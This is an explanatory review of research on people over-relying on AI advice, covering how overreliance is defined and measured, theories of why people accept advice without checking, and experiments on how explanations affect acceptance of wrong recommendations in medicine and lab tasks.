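# Overreliance on AI advice in teams: cognitive effort, acceptance of recommendations and team performance

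## What is overreliance on AI advice, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on AI advice means accepting a recommendation, prediction or answer from an AI system when it is wrong. Psychologists, computer scientists and clinical researchers study it in settings where a person makes the final decision, such as reading mammograms, prescribing drugs or approving loans. Hospitals and banks leave the decision to a person partly in the hope of catching the system's mistakes. Most research on how often overreliance occurs has looked at people working alone.

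In an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, an AI system flagged a newly arrived patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The charge nurse, who supervised the other nurses, told Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the usual large volume of fluid could back up into her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order, citing the alert, and Hart refused, Scientific American reported. A physician then intervened and the patient received a slow infusion, according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. The alert may have been right about the sepsis, but the treatment that hospital protocol called for was wrong for this patient, and the charge nurse accepted it over a colleague's objection.

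### Reliance, trust and automation bias

Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. All three terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A hurried clinician, for example, may follow a system they distrust. A questionnaire about trust is therefore no substitute for counting how often people accept wrong advice.

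Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation research, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) warns clinicians that they show the same tendency when they accept an AI reading of a medical image "as being accurate and complete without adequate review".

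That wording describes a process, whereas overreliance describes an outcome, and either can occur without the other. A radiologist who accepts a correct reading without looking at the image shows automation bias, but an experiment that counts accepted errors will not detect it. A radiologist who studies the image for ten minutes, remains unsure and accepts a wrong reading has over-relied on the advice despite checking. Some researchers also use "automation bias" much more narrowly, for cases in which a person abandons a right answer for wrong advice, so readers have to check what a study counted before interpreting its "automation bias rate".

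The words "accurate" and "complete" in the Australian guidance correspond to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* adds the condition that the clinician already has information contradicting the advice. The charge nurse in Nevada had such information, because Hart had explained the danger. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers, each working alone, examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A study that counts only accepted recommendations would not detect this drop, because the readers had not been given any false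 recommendations.

### The standard experiment

Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to know whether advice was wrong when someone accepted it. Experimenters therefore choose tasks with known answers and make sure that some of the advice is wrong. They often use planted errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations, to see whether people catch them. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read cases with suggestions that were presented as an AI's but written by the researchers. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 cases, to build credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

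Planted errors give an experimenter enough mistakes to count, but they make the experiment less realistic. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and participants who notice so many mistakes may grow warier than they would be at work. Experimenters can instead use a working system and study the errors it makes on its own. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

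To find out what the advice changed, researchers need to know what people would have answered without it. In a sequential design, each participant answers, sees the advice and may then revise. In a concurrent design, the advice appears with the task, and researchers compare the answers with those given without advice, either by a separate control group or in an earlier session. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used a sequential or multi-step procedure. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or online crowd workers, so these methods were developed mainly with people who had no professional stake in the task.

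The sequential design lets researchers see how a person's answer changes after AI advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may stick to a first answer once they have committed to it, and that many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the AI's output appears. For example, a radiologist whose screen already shows the AI's marks never gives an unaided reading. Rosbach and colleagues put two weeks between the unaided and aided sessions, which makes it harder for participants to repeat a remembered answer. But over a gap that long, ordinary inconsistency can also affect the results. Observers disagree widely about tumour cell percentages, and some of the pathologists might have changed their estimates even without AI. The researchers could have measured how many did so by adding a second unaided session.

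Many papers on AI advice use "human-AI team" to mean one person using one system, and "team performance" to mean that person's score. This causes confusion because the results are about individuals working without discussion, differences in seniority or colleagues who might object. "Team" is better kept for two or more people deciding together.

### One set of answers, several rates

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one person works through 100 yes-or-no cases, first alone and then with AI advice that is wrong on 20 of them. On those 20, the person first answers 15 correctly but then switches to the AI's wrong answer on 7 of them. The person's other 5 first answers are wrong. They match the AI's answers, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, and the person keeps them. On the 80 cases where the AI is right, the person first answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly.

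| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | Wrong final answers that match the AI, by all wrong advice | 12/20 = 60% |
| Harmful switching | Right first answers dropped for wrong advice, by all right first answers that met wrong advice | 7/15 = 47% |
| Harmful switches among disagreements | The same 7 switches, by all cases where the first answer and the AI differed | 7/35 = 20% |
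| Harmful switches among all cases | The same 7 switches, by every case | 7/100 = 7% |

The person's behaviour is the same in every row. A study reporting 60% and a study reporting 7% may have observed the same behaviour, so readers can compare overreliance rates across papers only after checking which numerator and denominator each paper used.

Agreement with wrong advice is the broadest count, and the only one of the four available in a concurrent design without first answers. It includes the 5 cases in which the advice changed nothing. Whether to count those cases depends on the purpose. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes would count all 12 uncaught mistakes, while a psychologist studying how the advice affected people's judgment would count only 7. Researchers can estimate the 7 with a control group. If similar people without advice get about 5 of the 20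 wrong and the advised group gets 12 wrong, the effect of the advice is the difference of about 7, though researchers can't tell from this comparison which individual answers changed.

Harmful switching isolates the influence of the advice, but it leaves out anyone who did not start with a right answer, which includes most novices on a hard task. The rate of harmful switches among all cases comes closest to the damage a workplace would see, but it depends heavily on how often the AI errs. If someone kept the same habits but used an AI that erred on 2 cases in 100 instead of 20, harmful switches would fall from 7% of cases to 0.7%.

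Rosbach and colleagues measured overreliance as a share of all aided assessments, which came from pathologists working individually. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In about 7% of the aided assessments, a correct unaided estimate became incorrect after wrong advice. That is low compared with the rates in many other studies, but an earlier report on this line of work, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), explains that existing research typically counts all acceptance of false advice, not only such reversals. The pathologists may have been more careful than participants in other studies, but the 7% alone cannot establish that.

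Researchers are not close to agreeing on a common measure. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 experiments by how they defined reliance. Ten judged only whether the final answer accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Another ten used a 2023 scheme that excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start and measures how people resolved the disagreements. Its measure of "relative self-reliance" is the share of right first answers that people kept after receiving wrong advice, 8/15 or 53% in the invented example. This is one minus the rate of harmful switching. The remaining two experiments classified every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence had helped or hurt.

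### Weight of advice

Estimates on a scale need a different measure, because a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice captures how far:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person fully adopted it. A negative value means the person moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means they overshot it. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to drop the case.

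Rosbach and colleagues discuss two common ways to handle out-of-range values, each with a drawback. Some researchers clip all values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. Others divide the absolute size of the person's shift by the sum of that shift and the absolute distance remaining to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1 but doesn't show the direction of movement. If the pathologist had reacted against the AI and dropped from 20% to 10%, the original formula would give −0.5, but the absolute version would give 0.25, the same value as for moving a quarter of the way towards the advice.

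The larger limitation is that the formula does not include the correct answer, so the weight can be 0.5 whether the advice was excellent or absurd. Averaging one's own estimate with an independent and well-meant second opinion is usually sensible, and Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. A high weight therefore shows influence, but it is evidence of overreliance only when the advice was wrong. In the example, if the true value were 20%, moving to 30% would take the pathologist across the 25% threshold and turn a correct classification into a wrong one. If the true value were 35%, the same move would improve the estimate.

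### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

All the counts of accepted errors judge a decision by its outcome, so they can penalize reasonable choices. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the user cannot check a particular case, following the advice is reasonable, but 5 times in 100 it will be counted as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It separates how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

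Their method counts only disagreements between the person and the AI, because when the two agree, following the AI gives the same answer as following one's own judgment. The reliance level is the share of disagreements on which the person follows the AI. In the invented example, the AI was wrong in 15 of the 35 disagreements and right in the other 20. The person followed the AI on 7 of the 15. If the person also followed it on 13 of the 20, the reliance level is 20/35, or 57%, and the final score is 81 correct answers out of 100.

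Guo and colleagues then calculate a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score from always following whichever source is better overall. Here the AI alone gets 80 right and the person alone gets 75, so the floor is 80. The ceiling is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses the likelier one. If the case material always showed which answer, if either, was right, the ceiling would be 95, because both answers are wrong on 5 cases.

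Between the two they place the ideal decision-maker under a handicap: he or she must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but may choose the best cases for doing so. With R for the ceiling, R₀ for the floor, Rᵐ for the handicapped score and B for the person's actual score, the losses are:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

In the example, the ideal decision-maker would also side with the AI in 57% of disagreements, the 20 where it was right. The handicap makes no difference, so Rᵐ equals 95 and the reliance loss is zero. The discrimination loss is (95 − 81)/(95 − 80), or 93%. This person accepted 60% of the wrong advice but followed the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker would have. The loss came from the choice of cases, because the person accepted 7 wrong suggestions and refused 7 right ones among the disagreements. A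 general warning to trust the AI less would probably reduce the first kind of error and increase the second.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalysed an online experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which individuals answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to overrely. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the lost score came from following it on the wrong questions. Another reanalysis, of individuals predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, found that those who answered before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is some evidence that the sequential design changes the behaviour it is meant to record.

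The method has its own limits. When every case is a unique text, researchers must estimate the ceiling from the same data they are judging, which can give the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight. Guo and colleagues' conclusions held when they used a coarser estimate that avoids this problem. The framework also treats each decision as a choice between two given answers, so it does not suit estimates of tumour percentages, where people can settle between the two. Researchers cannot use it to tell whether someone with a high discrimination loss misjudges the AI or themselves. In this framework, "over-reliance" means following the AI too often overall, rather than accepting a particular piece of wrong advice.

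Every measure that starts from a first answer is also harder to apply to groups, because a group has several first answers. If two of three doctors are right before they see the AI's advice and all three end up wrong, an experimenter can count two harmful switches by individual doctor or one by joint decision.

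## Why do people accept AI advice without checking it?

Researchers have offered two main explanations for why people accept AI advice without checking it. One is that people settle on rules of thumb about when to trust a system and seldom analyse individual recommendations. If so, making advice easier to check will help little until something makes them stop and think. The other is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and often decide it isn't worth it. In that case, making checking easier might be enough. The experiments behind both explanations tested individuals, most of them lay people recruited online, rather than groups or clinical teams.

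### Rules of thumb

Dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized, distinguishes fast, automatic, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 2 takes cognitive effort, the mental work of solving a task or checking advice about it. In one version of the theory, which Shaw and Nave (2026) review in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people rely on intuition by default and reason deliberately only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure.

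Someone who has watched an AI system get dozens of cases right may form the rule that it is usually right, or right about routine cases. When the next recommendation looks like the earlier ones, the person applies the rule and feels no need to look closer. For example, a nurse who has seen a hundred correct sepsis alerts may act on the next one without opening the patient's chart. The theory also predicts that people who score high on need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, will question a first impression more often.

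### Weighing the cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. They took their framework from behavioural economics, where people choose between ways of working by comparing what each one costs with what it is likely to bring. Someone who receives AI advice has three options:

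- Do the task alone and ignore the advice. This takes the full effort of the task.
- Check the advice, using an explanation if there is one. An explanation is anything that appears with the advice to show why the system gave it, such as highlighted evidence or a written rationale. The time and effort this takes is the verification cost.
- Accept the advice. This takes almost no effort, but the person also accepts the system's errors.

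People pick the option with the highest "subjective utility", which is roughly the expected reward minus the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh these subconsciously. The framework is verbal, but an example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and effort can be measured in cents.

| Option | Chance of a right answer | Expected reward | Effort | Net value |
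|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 80% | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Do the task alone | 90% | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Check with a difficult explanation | 95% | 47.5 | 12 | 35.5 |
| Check with an easy explanation | 95% | 47.5 | 3 | 44.5 |

With the difficult explanation, the person does best by accepting, and will overrely whenever the AI is wrong. With the easy one, checking wins. In general, checking beats accepting when

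reward × gain in accuracy > verification cost

Here checking raises the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points, which is worth 7.5 cents, so a check is worthwhile if the person values the effort at less than that. If a right answer paid only 1 cent, even the easy check would take more effort than the gain was worth. By the same inequality, checking becomes less worthwhile as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI were right 94% of the time, checking would gain one percentage point, worth half a cent, and a person who knew this would sensibly stop checking.

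The framework offers a reason why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Reading a written rationale for the answer to a comprehension question, for instance, can take about as much effort as reading the passage itself, so an explanation like that does not make the answer easier to check.

### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas with mazes, whose difficulty they could adjust without requiring expertise. Each maze had four possible exits and a grid of 10 × 10 (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its suggested path ran through a wall. The 731 participants, all online workers in the United States, first practised with feedback and then worked without it. In most of the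 studies they received a flat $4 for about 20 minutes. The researchers counted any agreement with wrong advice as overreliance, although someone guessing at random would agree with it 25% of the time.

Study 1 varied the difficulty of the maze and whether participants saw the AI's path highlighted on it. In Study 2, new participants got the path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. Study 3 used only hard mazes and added two explanations that made errors more obvious. One was a highlighted path that stopped where it hit a wall, and the other was a "salient" path that turned blue after crossing the wall. Study 4, also with hard mazes, paid each participant 1 cent per right answer in one half and 50 cents in the other. Studies 2 and 3 reused participants from earlier conditions as comparison groups, so the group sizes below add up to more than the total.

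| Study | People | Comparison | Difference in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Medium minus easy mazes, no explanation | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| 1 | | No explanation minus highlighted path, easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | | No explanation minus highlighted path, medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | | No explanation minus highlighted path, hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
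| 2 | 340, 170 of them new | Written minus highlighted path, medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2 | | Written minus highlighted path, hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | 286, 31 of them new | No explanation minus path that stops at the wall, hard | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| 4 | 114 | 1 cent minus 50 cents, hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4 | | No explanation minus highlighted path, hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

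The differences are given on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points, so their direction and interval are more informative than their size. If an interval includes zero, the data do not show a clear difference.

Most of the results match the framework's predictions. The highlighted path made no visible difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit about as quickly by themselves, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones. The prediction for medium mazes failed. Written directions did no better than no explanation. Overreliance fell to 0% with the salient explanation, but only 15 people saw it and Study 3 was exploratory.

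The payment result matters most for the argument because the mazes and the quality of the AI stayed the same at both pay rates, and only the value of a right answer changed. Employers can rarely pay per correct decision, but Vasconcelos says the bonus stands in for other benefits, such as satisfaction in the work, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

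### Putting a price on effort

Study 5 measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. It used effort discounting, a method that offers a series of choices between a mentally harder task at full pay and an easier one at lower pay. The harder task was a maze for 100 credits, and the easier one was a maze with the AI's explanation, at first for 50 credits. If a participant chose the harder maze, the offer for the easier one rose to 75. If they then chose the easier one, the offer fell to 62.5. After five choices, the final offer was meant to be the amount at which the participant found the two options equally attractive. Someone whose final offer was 70 credits valued the explanation at 30 credits.

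The 76 participants each compared two kinds of help. Half valued the highlighted path 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29). The other half valued it 19 credits more than written directions (95% interval 10 to 28). In the medium maze, 19 credits were worth about 2 cents.

These prices are rough. The paper describes the harder option both as a maze with the AI's suggestion but no explanation and as a maze done alone, so it is unclear whether participants were pricing the explanation or the whole system. Also, under the printed rule for adjusting the offers, someone who takes the easier maze at 50 credits and again at 25 would next be offered 37.5, when the offer should keep falling. If the software followed that rule, the prices understate how much such people would have given up. Neither problem explains why people preferred the help that had also reduced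 overreliance in the earlier studies.

A more serious difficulty is that the framework can be made to fit almost any result after the fact. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had preregistered two similar studies, recording their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia text, which was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped well short of the planned number of participants. Their explanation was that five paragraphs took little extra effort because people could skim for keywords, and at least 17 of 57 people in one hard condition reported skimming, scanning or searching. This is plausible, but if researchers decide how much effort a task took only after seeing whether overreliance changed, no result can count against the framework. They need a measure of effort that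 does not depend on the outcome.

### Time as a cost

Time is easier to control than effort, and *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) varied it directly to study anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or answer one sees. In the classic account, people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but adjusting takes effort, and they stop once they reach a plausible answer. Some psychologists regard this as a reasonable trade between accuracy and time, which makes this explanation similar to the cost-benefit account.

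Rastogi and colleagues express the bias as a distortion of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

P(answer | case, advice) ∝ P(case | answer)^α × P(advice | answer)^β × P(answer)^γ

The three terms are the evidence in the case, the evidence from the advice and the person's prior belief. An ideal reasoner has all three exponents at 1. Anchoring on the AI means that β, the exponent on the advice, is above 1. Suppose a student's record favours "fail" by 3 to 1, the AI's advice favours "pass" by 2 to 1, and the person has no prior belief either way. The ideal reasoner gets odds of 3 to 2 for "fail". With β = 2, the advice counts as 4 to 1, the odds become 4 to 3 for "pass", and the person follows the AI against the stronger evidence.

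In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a course. They saw the AI's prediction together with the student's details and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction to make it wrong. Participants accepted 52% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. They could not move on until the time ran out, so answering quickly could save them mental effort but no time.

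The second experiment, with 479 people, suggests that extra time has a weaker effect. The AI received only seven of the ten facts available to participants, so people had a real chance of correcting it. One group got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. On the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, this group was right only 37.5% of the time, about the same as groups whose time did not depend on confidence. People without AI advice, who also had 25 seconds, got 61.8% of those cases right. Another group had the same time limits but also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and got 43.8% right. The label may have shown people where checking was most useful, or it may have given them a new rule of thumb, to distrust the AI when the label reads "low". The experiment cannot separate these explanations or show what the label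 would have done without the extra time. Overall accuracy was about 61% to 62% in every group.

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) describes experiments in which participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks. They gave a first answer without AI, then had a limited time to consider the AI's suggestion. Those who had longer for this second step were more likely to follow the AI, although people generally tended to keep their first answers. Some of the suggestions they adopted may have been right.

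Anchoring can reconcile the two findings. In the student task, people saw the AI's prediction from the start, and time helped them move away from it. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, people had already committed to their own answer, and time helped them move from it towards the AI's. In the formula, the first answer acts as a prior belief, and a γ above 1 means that people give it too much weight. More time would bring either exponent closer to 1. However, this interpretation combines results from different tasks and participants. A proper test would vary both the order of the two answers and the time available within one task.

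*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that when people gave their own answer before seeing AI advice, their overreliance on the advice rose marginally under time pressure, although anchoring on their own answer should have lowered it. But the researchers did not separately vary the time for answering and the time for considering the advice, and a rushed first answer may be a weak anchor. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that pathologists also moved slightly further towards AI advice under time pressure, with an average shift of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 without time pressure.

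### Effort when the adviser is a chatbot

A language model can answer almost any question fluently and give reasons, which changes what checking involves. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use such tools at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. Respondents who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. They tended to find thinking tasks less effortful with AI, but they also said their effort shifted from producing material to verifying it and fitting it to their needs. They named time pressure and not realizing that critical thinking was needed as two of the obstacles to it. The second sounds more like following a rule of thumb than weighing the effort of checking.

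The effort was self-reported, and people may not remember how carefully they checked something. Those who distrust AI may also like to think of themselves as careful. Lee and colleagues asked about visible actions, such as comparing an output with other sources, because they thought people would find it hard to observe their own critical thinking. The survey is also correlational, so it cannot show that confidence in AI caused anyone to think less.

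Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which people delegate part of the work but keep thinking. In three preregistered experiments, participants worked on seven puzzles from a test in which the answer that comes quickly to mind is appealing but wrong. Most could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the appealing wrong one on others, each with a short rationale.

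In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

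The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people tend to give the same wrong answers without it. A better estimate of the harm is the drop of about 14 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%, across all the puzzles, including those for which nobody opened the chat.

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. They opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% without a deadline, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% compared with 74.6%). This doesn't fit well with the idea that people accept advice simply to save effort, which predicts that a deadline would make them rely on the chatbot more. However, typing a question and reading the reply also uses up some of the 30 seconds, so the deadline gave participants a reason not to consult it.

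In the third experiment, with 450 people, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, though they still followed more than half. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. A general loss of trust would have lowered both acceptance rates, so these participants must have told right answers from wrong ones more often. Because they received payment and feedback together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

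Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from people's answers and did not measure effort directly. In their pooled analysis, they counted people as having surrendered if they consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. This happened in 73.2% of the cases where the chatbot was wrong. The count includes anyone who worked through the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing.

### Which observations would tell the accounts apart?

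Some of the most common findings fit both accounts. People who trust AI more follow it more, but trust could work as a rule of thumb or as an estimate that checking will gain little. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, cited by Vasconcelos and colleagues, clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. They wanted grounds for a general rule because checking each case took too much time. Need for cognition does not distinguish between the accounts either, since people who enjoy thinking also find it less effortful. Its effects are mixed: it made no clear difference to the benefit of explanations in hard mazes, but in the pooled chatbot data people who scored higher were somewhat less affected by whether the AI was right or wrong.

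In the experiment on students' grades, even participants who had only 10 seconds rejected 48% of the planted errors but only about 10% of the AI's other predictions. They were therefore not applying one blanket rule, which would have led them to accept good and bad advice alike. The researchers had picked errors that participants should have been able to recognise, so the gap would probably be smaller elsewhere.

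A stronger test changes the stakes but keeps the system and the task the same. In the clearest example, the maze study with two rates of pay, people checked better when a right answer was worth more. Dual-process theorists can reply that money also motivates people to think deliberately, so the result counts only against the idea that people apply their rules regardless of the stakes. They can make a similar reply about cognitive forcing, which uses interface steps that make people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues designed such steps to prompt deliberate thought, and overreliance fell, but Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the steps worked by making the advice harder to accept without checking.

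The two explanations lead to different predictions about errors that are quick to check but easy to overlook. If people mainly weigh the effort of checking, they should catch such an error about as often as a conspicuous one that takes equally long to verify, but if they think deliberately only when something seems off, they should miss it. The blue path in the maze made errors both easier to verify and more conspicuous, so it can't show which explanation is right.

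An experimenter could separate the two by putting the evidence behind a button, varying how long it takes to open and how much a right answer pays, and recording whether people open it before accepting the advice in each case. Effort discounting could also help predict individual behavior, because people who give up the most pay to avoid mental work should be the least likely to click the button when the evidence is slow to open. The maze studies compared only group averages, and the pricing study used different people from the studies that measured overreliance.

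## When do explanations expose a wrong recommendation, and when do they make it more persuasive?

Designers often add explanations to AI advice in the hope that people will notice when the advice is wrong. If a system says it recommends a drug because the patient has high blood pressure, but the chart shows normal readings, a doctor can reject the advice. Bansal and colleagues tested this in their 2021 experiment with two tasks, answering law school admission questions and judging whether reviews were positive or negative. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and participants' accuracy was no higher than when they saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it.

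An explanation that makes advice easier to check should lead people to accept more right advice and less wrong advice. If it only makes the advice more convincing, they should accept more of both. An average over all cases can hide these effects, because better decisions when the advice is right offset worse decisions when it is wrong. Most of the later experiments therefore report results for right and wrong advice separately. They tested individuals, including some clinicians, but not groups or clinical teams.

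### Written rationales

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each. An AI system suggested one finding for each image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a written rationale, 20 with a saliency map (a heat map of the areas that most influenced the model) and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation could score well even if the suggestion was wrong, for example by describing a real shadow on the lung but attributing it to the wrong disease.

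Overall accuracy was similar whether people had no explanation, a heat map, a written rationale or both. But when the suggestion was wrong, people who had only the written rationale were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than with the heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When most details in the rationale for a wrong diagnosis were correct, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the diagnosis than when they had no explanation. They also liked the written rationales best, and thought the heat-map system was 17% less accurate than the one that gave written reasons, although the same model produced all the suggestions.

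In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a larger experiment on how far written explanations shift people's beliefs. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 257 medical students made 3,855 decisions about which of five drugs to prescribe. They divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The model was right 73.4% of the time, while students working without it averaged 61.7% on similar questions. Compared with advice alone, advice with an explanation raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

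Khanna and colleagues then used these revisions to calculate how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. In a simplified case with two drugs, someone who considers both equally likely to be correct should become 73% confident in the drug recommended by an adviser who is right 73% of the time. Someone who becomes 88% confident is treating the adviser as 88% accurate. The students who saw explanations revised their beliefs as if the AI were 88.2% accurate on the cases it got right and 79.2% accurate on those it got wrong.

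Some of that excess may be reasonable, because an explanation can remind a student of a fact about a drug, and this can justify a larger revision than the AI's track record would. Explanations also account for only part of the excess. They raised the implied accuracy by 4.3 points, so the students must have overrated recommendations without explanations as well. The harm was greatest among the more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves. For them, explanations added 3.6 points when the advice was right and took away 12.4 when it was wrong. At the AI's actual accuracy, this group would have done slightly better without explanations.

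Khanna and colleagues think explanations can make wrong recommendations more persuasive because of how language models write. A human adviser who is unsure tends to hesitate or hedge, which listeners can take as a warning. A language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, but readers still treat fluency as a sign of a right answer.

Lay people were also easily swayed by AI advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in images. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. When it was right, its prediction alone raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and a prediction with a written rationale raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, the prediction alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and a prediction with a rationale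 lowered it by 21.1.

The same researchers gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin diseases in their own words, with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, with or without a rationale, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to medical expertise. But without AI, the doctors' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not lower it. A comparison with 320 medical students has a similar weakness. The researchers classed people as "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, which includes anyone who could not have solved the remaining cases alone. The doctors may well have been harder to mislead, but a count of how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be better evidence.

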